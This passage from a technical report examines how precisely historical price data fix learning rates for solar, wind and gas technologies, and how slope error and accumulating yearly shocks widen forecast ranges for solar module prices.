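The IEA calls this spending an investment because it expects society to get the money back. Once the price falls below the target, each further unit costs less than the alternative. Setting the integral to zero gives the point at which the accumulated savings equal the earlier excess. In the 75% example, at any of the three learning rates, cumulative production has to reach about 3.1 times its level when the price reached the target. With 25% annual growth, that takes only five more years, or six and a half at a 20% learning rate with the 5% discount rate.

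This argument is strong only if the growth continues. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative production must reach 232 times today's total before the savings repay the excess. If annual output stayed flat at a quarter of today's total, that would take more than 600 years after the crossing. The calculation also depends on the price continuing to fall at the same rate below the target while competitors get no cheaper.

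The savings from early purchases may go to people who didn't pay for them. A country that buys expensive panels early lowers the price for everyone who buys later, including its competitors' customers. The National Academies' *The Power of Change* (2016) accepts that such spillovers can justify public support in principle, and says the issue is how much.

The spending also may not have caused the savings. Nemet concluded that experience only weakly explains larger factories, more efficient modules and cheaper silicon, the main sources of solar's cost reductions. Silicon, for instance, got cheaper largely because of improvements made for the microchip industry. If prices would have fallen anyway, early buyers paid the excess without producing most of the later savings, and waiting would have been cheaper.

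In *Roles of diffusion patterns, technological progress, and environmental benefits*, Tibebu, Hittinger and colleagues apply a version of the repayment argument in a model of American subsidies. They count the value of avoided pollution as the return, including pollution avoided by later buyers attracted by lower prices. For rooftop solar, with a 15% learning rate, the best subsidy starts at $8 to $70 per megawatt-hour and declines, or is zero from the start, depending on the region. For wind farms, with a 9.8% learning rate, it starts at $20 to $60 per megawatt-hour and stays roughly constant, because the immediate environmental benefits already exceed the subsidy. The case for subsidising wind therefore depends much less on the learning rate than the case for solar, which depends heavily on later cost reductions. They also cite earlier studies in which subsidies stop being worthwhile below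 a critical learning rate.

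## How precisely can past data fix a learning rate?

Past prices fix a learning rate less precisely than a standard regression implies. A regression on three decades of solar module prices gives a learning rate of about 20%, with an error of less than half a percentage point, but separate regressions on ten-year stretches of the same record give rates from 12% to 30%. That range includes both 15% and 25%, and in the 75% example the learning investment is nearly eight times as high at 15% as at 25%.

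### The fitted line and its error

The usual method is to take logarithms of cost and cumulative production and find the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical misses. Write X for ln x and Y for ln c, with averages X̄ and Ȳ over n years, and let S = Σ(X − X̄)², which measures how widely production ranges. The experience exponent is then

b = −Σ(X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / S

and its standard error is

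σ_b = s / √S

Here s is the typical size of a miss, calculated by dividing the sum of the squared misses by n − 2 and taking the square root. If the misses are independent and their typical size stays the same throughout the record, the estimate has about a two-in-three chance of falling within one standard error of the true exponent, and a 95% chance of falling within two.

Differentiating the progress ratio, 2^(−b), gives the conversion that van Sark and colleagues recommend:

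σ_PR = ln 2 × PR × σ_b

The learning rate has the same error as the progress ratio. For example, an exponent of 0.313 ± 0.008 gives a progress ratio of 0.805, with an error of 0.693 × 0.805 × 0.008, or a little over 0.004.

The line also has an error in its height, which depends on where along the line one looks:

variance of ln c on the fitted line = s² [1/n + (X − X̄)²/S]

The second term is zero at the centre of the data, where the line pivots, and grows with the square of the distance from that centre. Because the line pivots there, a line that is too steep also starts too high. If the intercept is the price at one megawatt, the correlation between the slope and intercept errors is X̄ × σ_b divided by the intercept's standard error.

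Errors in the slope and intercept can be strongly correlated, as they are for solar modules. *Potential errors when fitting experience curves by means of spreadsheet software* (van Sark and Alsema, 2010) gives the exponent of 0.313 and the error in the intercept. Its figures imply a correlation of about 0.9 and put the centre of the data somewhere between 100 and 200 megawatts. The height of the line has a standard error of roughly 2% at the centre, 4.5% at one megawatt and 7% at a terawatt. A simulation that varied the slope and intercept independently would give about 12% at a terawatt. These are errors in the line only, and the price in any one year can miss the line by much more.

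### What the fit to solar prices can and can't tell

Van Sark and colleagues estimated a progress ratio of 0.794, with a standard error of 0.003, from solar prices for 1976–2006 in 2006 dollars. The first 26 years of data came from the market research firm Strategies Unlimited.

To see how scatter affects the progress ratio, they started with prices lying exactly on the fitted line, changed each one by a random percentage, refitted the curve, and compared the new ratio with the original. R² is the share of the variation in price that the curve accounts for.

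| Largest random change to a price | R² | Progress ratio | Standard error | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.000 | 0.7947 | 0.00008 | 0.0003 |
| 2.5% | 1.000 | 0.792 | 0.0007 | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 0.998 | 0.795 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 |
| 25% | 0.987 | 0.797 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.898 | 0.814 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.886 | 0.800 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 100% | 0.633 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

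Even random changes of up to 25% barely moved the progress ratio, because the record covers about 13 doublings and scatter has little effect on the slope over such a long range. But the standard errors look too small. The estimate was off by more than one standard error in four of the seven trials, and by more than three in two of those. Seven trials are too few to prove much, but the fitting method is a likely cause. The random changes were proportional to price, but van Sark and colleagues fitted the curve in dollars, with every dollar of error counting equally, so the expensive early years had both the largest errors and the most influence on the slope.

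From a larger set of trials they drew a rule of thumb: an R² of 0.95 goes with an error of about 0.01 in the progress ratio, and an R² of 0.98 with about 0.005. For a fit in logarithms, this follows from a formula that holds for any least-squares line:

σ_b / b = √[(1 − R²) / (R² (n − 2))]

The formula reproduces both figures with 31 years of data. With only ten years, an R² of 0.98 corresponds to an error of about 0.009, so the rule shouldn't be applied to shorter records. In *Learning curves and technology assessment*, McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2002) likewise warn against comparing the R² of records with different numbers of points.

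The prices of complete solar systems in the Netherlands show how misleading the comparison can be. Van Sark and colleagues had prices for 173 systems installed between 1992 and 2002 and fitted them in three ways.

| Fit to the Dutch prices | R² | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 173 systems separately | 0.54 | 0.899 ± 0.005 |
| Yearly averages, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.879 ± 0.016 |
| Yearly averages, weighted by their precision | 0.94 | 0.876 ± 0.010 |

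The fit to individual systems has the worst R² but the smallest standard error, because it has the most points. That error is probably too small, since systems installed in the same year share much of the same module price, so the 173 observations aren't independent. This fit also gives more weight to recent years, when most of the systems were built, which is why its progress ratio is higher. The third fit weights each yearly average by the inverse square of its error. This reduced the standard error from 0.016 to 0.010, but using individual systems instead of yearly averages changed the estimate by more than 0.02.

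A high R² is also easy to get when prices have fallen a long way. If a price drops by 95%, any smoothly falling line will account for most of the variation, even if individual years miss it by 10 or 20%. R² also measures fit to past data. For 1991 to 2000, van Sark and colleagues found an R² of 0.975 and a progress ratio of 0.704, or a learning rate of 30%, but the ten years starting in 1997 gave a learning rate of 12%.

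### Ten-year windows and the silicon shortage

Van Sark and colleagues got those two estimates from a moving-window analysis, refitting the curve to every ten-year stretch of the record. The results fall into fairly distinct groups.

| First year of the ten-year window | Progress ratio | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1983 (average) | 0.810 ± 0.014 | 19% |
| 1984 to 1987 (average) | 0.834 ± 0.005 | 17% |
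| 1989 to 1992 (average) | 0.717 ± 0.004 | 28% |
| 1997 | 0.884 ± 0.022 | 12% |

The errors on the averages are too small, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years. Even so, the gap between the lowest single-window estimate (0.704 ± 0.014) and the highest (0.884 ± 0.022) is about seven times its combined standard error. A constant slope with independent yearly deviations would almost never produce a gap that large.

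In the 75% example, a planner using a progress ratio of 0.794 ± 0.003 would expect to reach the target when cumulative production is between 60 and 69 times today's total. With the ratios from the extreme windows, the planner would expect to reach it at 15 times or about 2,400 times today's total.

The high ratio at the end of the record is mostly due to the silicon shortage of 2004 to 2006. Purified silicon made up about 30% of a module's cost in 2000. Manufacturers had cut silicon use from about 13 grams per watt to 10 within a few years, but the rising price of silicon outweighed the savings. The experience curve has no term for the price of raw materials, so the shortage appears in a regression as slower learning. Van Sark and colleagues expected the price rise to be temporary. They also doubted that solar was maturing, because it still supplied far less than 1% of electricity.

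The shortage had such a large effect on the last window because it came at the end, where a point has the most leverage on the slope. It made much less difference to the 31-year fit. Van Sark and colleagues found that windows of 15 or 20 years also gave steadier results, and suggested that ten years may be too short to average out changes in profit margins. However, a longer window is slower to show a real change in the learning rate.

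It's harder to say what happened around 1990. Van Sark and colleagues cite Parente and others, who found a structural break in 1991 using a formal test. Van Sark and colleagues argue that the break had already begun in 1988, because the results from their ten-year windows start to shift with the window that begins that year. But that window runs to 1997, and seven of its ten years fall in or after 1991, so the two results are compatible. Van Sark and colleagues suggest that the causes were more research funding in the early 1990s and slower market growth, which weakened prices. The second cause may have had little to do with production costs.

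### Why the formal error is too small

If the shortage made modules unusually expensive in 2005, they were probably unusually expensive in 2006 as well, so the second year adds less information than the first. The standard error formula nevertheless treats the two years as independent. Some dependence is certain in this series, because van Sark and colleagues had no 2006 price and assumed it was the same as in 2005.

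Errors are autocorrelated when each year's miss carries over a fraction ρ of the previous year's. In a long record, the true variance of the slope is then roughly (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the formal variance. The standard error should be about 1.7 times as large when ρ is 0.5, and about three times as large when ρ is 0.8. With ρ at 0.8, a standard error of 0.004 in the progress ratio becomes about 0.012.

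If the misses never fade, the formal error is wrong by much more, and it makes sense to fit yearly changes instead of levels. Lafond and colleagues do this. They take each year's change in log cost and log cumulative production, and fit a line that must pass through the origin. With X′ and Y′ for the yearly changes, the exponent is

b = −Σ X′Y′ / Σ X′²

and its standard error is the typical miss in a yearly change divided by √Σ X′².

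With their figures for the growth of solar production over 41 years, Σ X′² is about 4.7. If yearly price changes typically miss the line by 10%, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.046. The learning rate is then 23% with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, and two standard errors either way give a range of 18 to 28%. The 10% is only an illustration, but any realistic figure would give an error several times larger than ±0.003.

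Extra years of data also help less than the usual formula suggests. When production grows steadily, the error from a fit to levels shrinks with the length of the record raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the record cuts the error by a factor of 2.8. The error from a fit to yearly changes shrinks only with the square root of the length, so doubling the record cuts it by a factor of 1.4. If growth is perfectly steady, the second method uses only the first and last prices because the prices in between cancel out, so an unreliable first price from the 1970s affects the learning rate as much as the latest price does.

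### Fitting in logs or in money

The same 31 prices can give two learning rates, depending on the software. Van Sark and Alsema fitted the solar data with Excel's power trend line and got a progress ratio of 0.805. A program that fitted the power curve directly gave 0.794 ± 0.003. They found that Excel converts the data to logarithms and fits a straight line, a method they called "principally erroneous".

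That claim is too strong. A fit in logarithms minimises percentage errors, and a direct fit minimises errors in dollars. Which is better depends on how prices depart from the curve. The direct fit's errors have a standard deviation of $1.29 per watt, which is small for the first modules, at around $45, but more than half the 2006 price of $2.28. The direct fit also weights the same percentage error about 400 times as heavily at $45 as at $2.28, so it gives very little information about recent prices.

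Van Sark and Alsema argued for the direct fit partly because its misses look more like a normal distribution, but with 31 points this is weak evidence. They also ran an experiment in which they doubled and quadrupled the misses from the direct fit and added them back to the curve. The direct fit still gave 0.794, while the logarithmic fit rose to 0.813 and then 0.829. But the direct fit had to give 0.794, because they had built the new data from its own curve and misses. The experiment shows that the two methods' results differ more as scatter increases, but not which method is right.

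They also compared the methods on wind farms. For the United Kingdom, the direct fit gave a progress ratio of 0.805 ± 0.010 and Excel gave 0.811. For Spain, the direct fit gave 0.851 ± 0.016 and Excel gave 0.862. They describe the difference for Spain as larger than the error margin, but the difference is 0.011, which is less than the margin of 0.016.

The earlier study by van Sark and colleagues supports, or at least explains, the logarithmic fit. When they assumed the same percentage error in every year's price and weighted the direct fit accordingly, the progress ratio rose to 0.803, almost exactly Excel's figure. Other assumptions changed the ratio much more. If the errors were largest for the oldest data and shrank steadily over time, it was 0.898, because the fit then depended heavily on the shortage years. Leaving out 2003 to 2006 brought it back to 0.789. With errors that were larger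 in later years, it was 0.764.

Changing only the weighting moved the estimated learning rate from 10% to 24%. Van Sark and colleagues tentatively concluded that an error of 0.005 to 0.010 in the progress ratio was reasonable, but that range covers only the mildest of these weighting choices. For a price that has fallen twentyfold, equal percentage errors are the more believable starting assumption, and a logarithmic fit is the simplest way to apply it.

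### Which prices, and how much production?

The choice of data source can matter more than the choice of method. Nemet fitted experience curves to the two most comprehensive world surveys of solar module prices. One, by the analyst Paul Maycock, gave a learning rate of 26%, and the other, by Strategies Unlimited, gave 17%. If production grew by 15% a year, modules would reach $0.30 per watt in 2039 on the first curve and in 2067 on the second. The surveys differ most in the 1970s, when the industry was tiny. According to Van Sark and colleagues, they differ mainly at cumulative capacities below 30 megawatts.

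An analyst could drop the early years, but those few megawatts contain many of the doublings in the record, so S would be much smaller and the standard error larger. The estimates would still disagree. For 1981 to 2000, Parente and others found a progress ratio of 0.772, while van Sark and colleagues, using the Strategies Unlimited data, found 0.816.

Leaving early production out of the record has a more predictable effect: it makes learning look slower, and the bias is worst when the record starts late. Suppose an industry's cumulative production rises from 100 to 1,000 units while its cost falls by 20% per doubling, but the record omits the first 80 units. Cumulative production then appears to rise from 20 to 920 units, which is 5.5 doublings instead of 3.3. Spreading the same fall in cost over more doublings gives a learning rate of about 13% instead of 20%.

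The correction for inflation can be just as important, particularly for products whose production grows slowly. An extra 1% a year in the price index changes the exponent by 0.01 divided by the growth rate of cumulative production. For solar, using Lafond and colleagues' growth rate, this moves the learning rate by less than two percentage points. For an industry whose cumulative production grows by 5% a year, it can change the learning rate from 20% to 8%. Price indices for different goods can easily diverge by 1% a year, so for a mature industry the learning rate may depend mainly on which index the analyst picked.

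Exchange rates cause a similar problem when projects are spread over several countries. Smith (2020), in *Careful currency conversion*, describes how Johan Lilliestam and colleagues studied 1,990 large solar plants built in six countries between 2006 and 2016. Their estimate of the learning rate ranged from 27 to 33%, depending on which currency they converted the costs into. For 2006 to 2011 it ranged from 17 to 28%, and for 2011 to 2016 from 21 to 37%.

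In *Focusing on technological learning in learning rate assessments*, Lilliestam recalls discovering the effect by accident when he switched a study of solar thermal power from euros to dollars shortly before submitting it. Some learning rates were half as high in euros as in dollars. For one type of plant, costs had fallen in dollars but risen in euros. The group removes the currency swings by converting every year's costs at the exchange rate of a single base year. The results still depend on the base currency's inflation rate and on the price of imported parts.

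### Modules, systems and electricity

Analysts also have to decide what counts as the product. The Dutch systems had a learning rate of about 12%, compared with 21% for modules worldwide. Van Sark and colleagues suggest that Dutch module prices may not have followed the world market, or that inverters and mounting structures may have improved more slowly than modules. Modules benefit from production worldwide, while much of the experience in mounting and installation is local. A single learning rate for the whole system combines these different rates, so it changes as modules become a smaller share of the cost.

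McDonald and Schrattenholzer collected eight learning rates for wind power, ranging from 4 to 32%. The five based on the cost of capacity lie between 4 and 17%, and the three based on the cost of electricity lie between 18 and 32%. The studies cover different places and years, but there is also a good reason for the two measures to give different rates. Samadi (2018), in *The experience curve theory and its application*, points out that taller towers and longer blades raise the price of a turbine but also let it generate more electricity. A curve for the price per kilowatt includes the extra cost but not the extra electricity.

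Even the choice of which turbines to include can double the estimated learning rate. The rate for all Danish turbines in McDonald and Schrattenholzer's collection is 8%, but for turbines of at least 55 kilowatts it is 4%. None of these figures is wrong, but they suit different purposes. A planner who wants to know when wind power will become cheaper than coal power needs a rate based on the cost of electricity, while one budgeting for turbine purchases needs a rate based on turbine prices.

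### What published rates have in common

Samadi reviewed 67 studies of power-generation technologies, including 30 of onshore wind and 28 of solar, and found that learning rates were generally much higher for small, standardised products than for large plants built on site. In his own fits, for example, world solar module prices from 1975 to 2015 give a learning rate of 22%, with an R² of 0.93, while the cost of American wind projects from 1983 to 2015 gives 6%, with an R² of only 0.33. For nuclear and gas-fired plants, estimates vary so much between studies and periods that he doubts whether the experience curve is a suitable model.

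Data on gas-fired plants in McDonald and Schrattenholzer's collection support that doubt. Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to run a steam turbine, had a learning rate of −11% from 1981 to 1991 and 26% from 1991 to 1997. Both rates are based on prices, and McDonald and Schrattenholzer suggest that a few dominant suppliers may have kept prices high in the first period. For simple gas turbines, the rate fell from 22% in 1958 to 1963 to 9.9% in 1963 to 1980. Fitting both periods together gives 13%, which doesn't match the rate in either period.

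Learning in onshore wind also seems to have slowed. Samadi found that older studies based on worldwide deployment mostly gave learning rates of 10 to 19%, whereas three studies with data up to 2008, 2012 and 2014 gave only 2 to 8%. Steel and copper were expensive for part of that time, and annual installations grew more than tenfold between 2000 and 2009, which let turbine makers charge more. Easy improvements to the technology may also have been running out. It is hard to tell a temporary supply shortage from a lasting slowdown in learning using price data until the shortage ends.

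Learning rates can also rise. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examined eight energy technologies and found that five, including compact fluorescent lamps and installed solar systems, began to get cheaper faster at some point. It links each change at least partly to government standards or incentives. Some of these changes may not be real, because a line with a bend wherever the analyst chooses will always fit the data better than a straight one. But solar modules, gas turbines and wind also changed slope, and it would be hard to explain every case as noise.

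Economists disagree about which way the usual estimates err. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that they are generally too high because they count progress that would have happened anyway as an effect of production. He also finds that the estimates change with the specification. Mauleón (2016), in *Photovoltaic learning rate estimation*, changes the sample, allows for delayed effects and adds omitted variables, and concludes that solar's rate could be substantially higher than the usual 18 to 20%.

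Many of the 28 published solar studies rely on the same few price surveys and so share the same errors, which makes the average of their rates much less precise than an average of 28 independent studies would be. The spread between the rates is still useful if a planner first removes the studies that measure a different product or cost. For solar modules, McDonald and Schrattenholzer's long-run rates then run from 18 to 22%, and adding Nemet's two surveys widens the range to 17 to 26%. This wider range is close to the 18 to 28% from the illustration with yearly changes, and more than ten times as wide as the range implied by ±0.003.

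## How is the error carried into a range of future prices?

A range of future prices has to combine the error in the fitted slope with shocks that haven't happened yet. Its width depends mostly on the error model, the description of how costs depart from the curve. In a ten-year forecast of solar module prices, counting only the slope error from a standard regression gives a range of about 3.5% either side of the forecast, but letting yearly shocks accumulate gives a range from 9% to 97% of today's price.

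### Do shocks fade or accumulate?

As before, X is the logarithm of cumulative production and Y is the logarithm of unit cost. The simplest error model has costs scattering around a fixed line:

Y_t = a − b X_t + e_t

Here a sets the height of the line, and e_t is the price's deviation from the line in year t, which is independent of the deviations in other years. In this fixed-line model, a shortage that pushes module prices 15% above the line this year has no effect on next year's price.

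Lafond and colleagues model the yearly changes instead:

Y_t − Y_(t−1) = −b (X_t − X_(t−1)) + η_t

The shock η_t moves the cost in year t, and the following year starts from wherever that left it. Adding up all the changes since year 0 gives

Y_t = Y_0 − b (X_t − X_0) + η_1 + η_2 + … + η_t

In this accumulating-shock model, every past shock still affects today's cost. Modules that are 15% too expensive this year will still be 15% too expensive in ten years, unless later shocks cancel the difference.

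Forecasts from the two models also start at different prices. A forecaster using a fixed line expects the price to return to the line immediately, so a forecast made during the silicon shortage would begin with a sudden drop. In the model with accumulating shocks, the forecast starts at the latest price and follows the fitted slope.

Lafond and colleagues prefer accumulating shocks partly on theoretical grounds. They think it more reasonable that new experience produces new progress than that the total stock of experience fixes the level of a technology. For practical reasons, they also wanted one model for all 51 of their products that had a formula for the size of its forecast errors and could be fitted to only a few years of data at a time.

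Three checks all counted against the fixed line. The first used the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when each year's miss is unrelated to the last and close to 0 when the misses come in long runs. For about half the products, the statistic for the fixed line was lower than R². This is a standard warning of a spurious regression, in which two series seem closely related only because both have trends. Second, the fixed line generally left more variation unexplained than the fit to yearly changes. Third, augmented Dickey–Fuller tests generally showed no tendency for costs to return to the fitted line.

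These results are weaker than they look. The Dickey–Fuller test assumes that costs don't return to the line unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. Short records rarely provide enough, and 39 of the 51 records cover fewer than 20 years. Lafond and colleagues say that such tests have uncertain properties in small samples and that their own testing of the question wasn't rigorous. They also warn that fitting yearly changes is not a good way to avoid spurious regression here, because cumulative production grows so steadily and their equation has no separate time trend.

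Forecasting performance is better evidence. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied the accumulating-shock model to the exponential time trend, using costs for 53 technologies. On average, the model forecast more accurately than a fixed trend, especially a few years ahead.

Choosing the wrong model can make the stated error far too small or far too large. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated series of 100 observations with steady growth and compared the reported error in the growth rate with the true one. Fitting a fixed trend when shocks accumulated gave a standard error a twelfth of the true value, while fitting the yearly changes when shocks didn't accumulate gave one ten times too large.

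The same kind of calculation for a ten-year forecast from 40 years of data gives smaller but still important errors. The fixed-line range is about two and a half times too narrow if shocks accumulate, and the accumulating-shock range is about three times too wide if they don't. A range that is too wide is safer for most planners, but it could make a useful forecast look worthless.

The right range may well lie between the one from a fixed trend and the one from accumulating shocks. Clements and Hendry also forecast British national income from several dates in its history, and found that the fixed-trend ranges were generally too narrow and the accumulating-shock ranges too wide. Solar prices have probably had both temporary shocks, such as a shortage of silicon, and lasting ones, such as a better way of cutting wafers.

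### From yearly shocks to a forecast variance

The accumulating-shock model leads to a short formula for the forecast error. Suppose the forecaster has m yearly changes to fit and wants the cost τ years from now. Let G be the total growth in the logarithm of cumulative production over those τ years. The future cost will be

Y_(t+τ) = Y_t − bG + η_(t+1) + … + η_(t+τ)

The forecaster has an estimate of the exponent, b̂, and no way of knowing the future shocks, so the forecast is

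Ŷ_(t+τ) = Y_t − b̂G

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves the error:

error = (b̂ − b) G + η_(t+1) + … + η_(t+τ)

The first term is the slope error, multiplied by the distance along the curve. The rest is the sum of τ future shocks. If the shocks are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance τσ². The variance of the estimated slope is σ²/ΣX′², where X′ stands for the past yearly changes in X. The slope error comes only from past shocks, so it is independent of the future ones and the two variances add:

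V = σ² (τ + G²/ΣX′²)

If cumulative production grows at the same logarithmic rate r in the past and the future, then G is rτ and ΣX′² is mr². The growth rate cancels:

V = σ² (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond derive the same expression for the time trend, where the second term comes from error in the average yearly decline. The two models are equivalent when growth is perfectly steady, by Sahal's identity, so they have the same forecast errors.

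The τ term grows more slowly because good and bad years partly cancel. A slope error pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so its variance grows with the square of the horizon. The two terms are equal when τ equals m. With 40 yearly changes, slope error accounts for a fifth of the variance after ten years and half of it after 40. With only five yearly changes, it accounts for half of the variance after five years and two-thirds after ten. Extra years of past data therefore help a great deal with new technologies, but they do little for a ten-year forecast of solar prices, where most of the uncertainty comes from future year-to-year variation.

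How soon slope error exceeds the error from future shocks also depends on how production grows. If production grows half as fast in the next few decades as in the past, the forecast moves half as far along the curve each year, and slope error becomes the larger of the two only after 4m years. Uneven growth in the past also reduces slope error, because a regression estimates a slope more precisely when the points are more spread out. Lafond and colleagues note that experience curves should outperform time trends mainly for products with erratic growth, which are rare in their data.

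So far the shocks have been independent, but yearly changes in cost tend to be positively autocorrelated. Lafond and colleagues allow for this by letting part of each shock arrive a year late:

η_t = u_t + θu_(t−1)

A new disturbance u eventually moves the cost by (1 + θ)u, so each year adds (1 + θ)² times the variance of u to a long forecast. The variance of the yearly changes in the record is only (1 + θ²) times the variance of u. A forecaster who measures σ² from the record therefore has to multiply the forecast variance by the ratio of the two:

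V ≈ σ² × (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula is approximate because the shocks at either end of each period are only partly counted, but this matters little for long records and horizons.

Some of the autocorrelation comes from how analysts record prices. Most series give yearly averages. Farmer and Lafond cite a 1960 result by the economist Holbrook Working that averaging a randomly moving price makes successive changes look related. If the price moves continuously, averaging alone produces a θ of about 0.27. Farmer and Lafond's average estimate across technologies, leaving out eight extreme values, is also 0.27.

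### Solar prices ten years ahead

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measured a typical yearly shock of σ = 0.145, or roughly 15%, from 40 yearly changes. They set θ to 0.19, the average across their products after removing the extreme estimates.

With the fitted exponent of 0.380 and growth of 0.318 a year, the logarithm of the price falls by 1.21 in ten years. The median price is therefore e^(−1.21), or 30% of today's. The variance is

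V = 0.145² × (1.19²/1.036) × (10 + 100/40) = 0.0210 × 1.37 × 12.5 = 0.36

The standard deviation is 0.60, so a 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.60, or 1.17, on either side of the median on the logarithmic scale. Converted back to prices, the range is 9% to 97% of today's price. This 95% prediction interval should contain the actual price 19 times out of 20 if the model is right and production grows as assumed. There is about a 2% chance that modules will cost more in ten years than they do now.

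The ±0.003 error in solar's progress ratio would by itself give a range of about 3.5% either side of the median. The forecast range is far wider, and the table shows where the rest comes from.

| What the range includes | 95% range, as a share of today's price |
|---|---|
| Error of ±0.003 in the progress ratio | 29% to 31% |
| Slope error from a fit to yearly changes | 19% to 47% |
| The same slope error and ten years of independent shocks | 11% to 82% |
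| The same, with autocorrelation of 0.19 | 9% to 97% |

The choice of error model causes the first increase in the error. The ±0.003 comes from a fit to price levels that treats each year's deviation from the curve as independent. According to Clements and Hendry, if shocks accumulate, such a fit understates its slope error by a factor that grows with the square root of the length of the record. Scaling their twelvefold factor for 100 observations to the 31 years of that solar record gives a factor of about seven. Multiplying the error from the logarithmic fit to the same prices, a little over 0.004, by seven gives 0.03.

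This is close to the figure from the yearly changes. If we replace the illustrative 10% shock used earlier with the measured 14.5%, the standard error of solar's learning rate is about 3.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a learning rate of 16 to 30%.

Future shocks add even more uncertainty, which a more careful fit to past data cannot remove. A forecaster who uses a regression's slope error as the range for future prices therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty. Chatfield (1998) warns more generally in *Prediction Intervals* that forecast ranges tend to be too narrow, because forecasts often miss by more than the fit to past data suggests.

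A fixed line would give a much narrower range, even with every error included. If solar's yearly changes came from independent misses around a fixed line, each miss would have a standard deviation of about 10%, because each yearly change contains two misses. Under Clements and Hendry's formula for a fixed trend, the range after ten years would then be 24% to 37%, assuming today's price is on the line. Even with 41 years of data, the choice between these error models still matters more than the uncertainty about the slope.

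The accumulating-shock range also depends on numbers that we can't estimate very precisely from the solar record. The next table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption | Median after ten years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 9% to 97% |
| Solar's own autocorrelation, −0.019 | 30% | 11% to 80% |
| Autocorrelation of 0.63 | 30% | 7% to 119% |
| Yearly shocks of 10% | 30% | 13% to 67% |
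| Production growth of 0.15 a year | 57% | 19% to 166% |

Solar's own yearly changes show almost no autocorrelation, so the 0.19 comes entirely from other products. Farmer and Lafond used a higher value, 0.63, which they chose to match the size of the errors when they forecast past costs. They pool products because, they argue, an estimate from a single short series is too unreliable to use. This is convincing for a product with 10 or 15 years of data, but less so for solar, which has 40 yearly changes. With 0.63, their forecast starting in 2013 gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

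The size of the yearly shocks is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond found that costs fluctuate more in technologies that improve faster. Their fitted line gives a yearly shock of about 10% for a technology that improves as fast as solar did in their data, but solar's measured shock was 15%. They attribute the wide range for solar to its large deviation from trend early this century. If a temporary shortage caused most of that deviation, treating it as a typical permanent shock makes the range too wide. But excluding it just because it has a known cause would be risky, since the next shock will probably have an identifiable cause too.

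Slower production growth has the largest effect. With growth of 0.15 a year, which is much closer to current solar forecasts than the historical rate is, the median price falls by only 43% in ten years, and the chance that modules end up more expensive than today rises from 2% to about 15%. Slope error matters less because the industry moves a shorter distance along the curve, but the model still adds a full-sized shock every year. A planner therefore shouldn't treat the range calculated from the historical growth rate as a forecast.

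The forecaster also has to estimate σ, so the forecast errors follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With 40 yearly changes, this only raises the top of the range from 97% to 100% of today's price. With five yearly changes and the same values otherwise, the 95% range would run from about 2% of today's price to almost four times today's price. The formula is less accurate for records this short, but five changes are still too few to support a ten-year forecast without data from other technologies.

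### The median and the mean

The 30% forecast is a median, so the price has an even chance of falling above or below it. The model's range is symmetric for the logarithm of the price, so the price is lognormally distributed, with a long upper tail. The mean is higher than the median because an error that doubles the price adds more dollars than an equally likely error that halves it subtracts.

For a lognormal distribution,

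mean = median × e^(V/2)

With a variance of 0.36, the mean is 36% of today's price, which is 20% above the median. A planner who has to buy a fixed number of modules in ten years should use the mean to calculate the expected bill, even though there is about a 62% chance that the actual price will be lower. The median is the better choice for a planner who wants a single guess that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

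The gap between the median and the mean grows with time. The logarithm of the median falls in proportion to τ, but V contains a term in τ², so at a long enough horizon the mean stops falling and starts to rise. With solar's 40 yearly changes, this takes about 150 years and has no practical importance. With only five yearly changes and the same other values, it takes less than 20 years. The mean rises because there is a small chance that the true trend is upwards, and an upward trend extended far enough leads to enormous prices.

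Farmer and Lafond forecast the median for this reason, and also because it doesn't depend on the estimated variance. An average of simulated prices can therefore be misleading for a young technology, since it may depend mostly on a few extreme cases. Readers of a published forecast should check whether it gives the median or the average, because the two can easily differ by as much as the results of separate studies.

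### Building the range by simulation

The formula works for one product on a steady growth path. For more complicated cases, such as uneven growth or the combined cost of several technologies, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the forecast thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. A full simulation has six steps.

1. **Perturb the data.** Change each past price and production figure by a random amount within its measurement error.
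2. **Refit the curve.** The altered data give a slightly different exponent.
3. **Add the slope error.** Even perfect measurements would leave the exponent uncertain, because real shocks affected past prices. Draw a new exponent from the range that its standard error allows.
4. **Draw a production path.** Growth may continue, slow down or stop.
5. **Draw the future shocks.** Draw one for each year, add it to the running total, and calculate the price.
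6. **Repeat and sort.** The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated prices in a given year are the ends of the 95% range.

To test the code, the forecaster can skip the first two steps and fix the production path. The simulated solar range should then match the 9% to 97% from the formula.

Measurement errors need different treatment from shocks. Recording one year's price 10% too high doesn't affect later prices, so the error shouldn't accumulate. It does distort two yearly changes, raising the change into that year and lowering the change out of it. Adding independent errors of 10% to the solar prices would raise the measured σ from 0.145 to about 0.20. The recorded prices already contain measurement errors, so the forecaster should take σ from the original data to avoid the risk of counting the same noise twice.

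If a forecaster's uncertainty about solar's average production growth over the next ten years has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the historical 0.318, it adds only about a tenth to the variance of the simulated price. Centring the simulated paths on the wrong growth rate causes a much larger error because it moves the whole price range, as in the last row of the table above.

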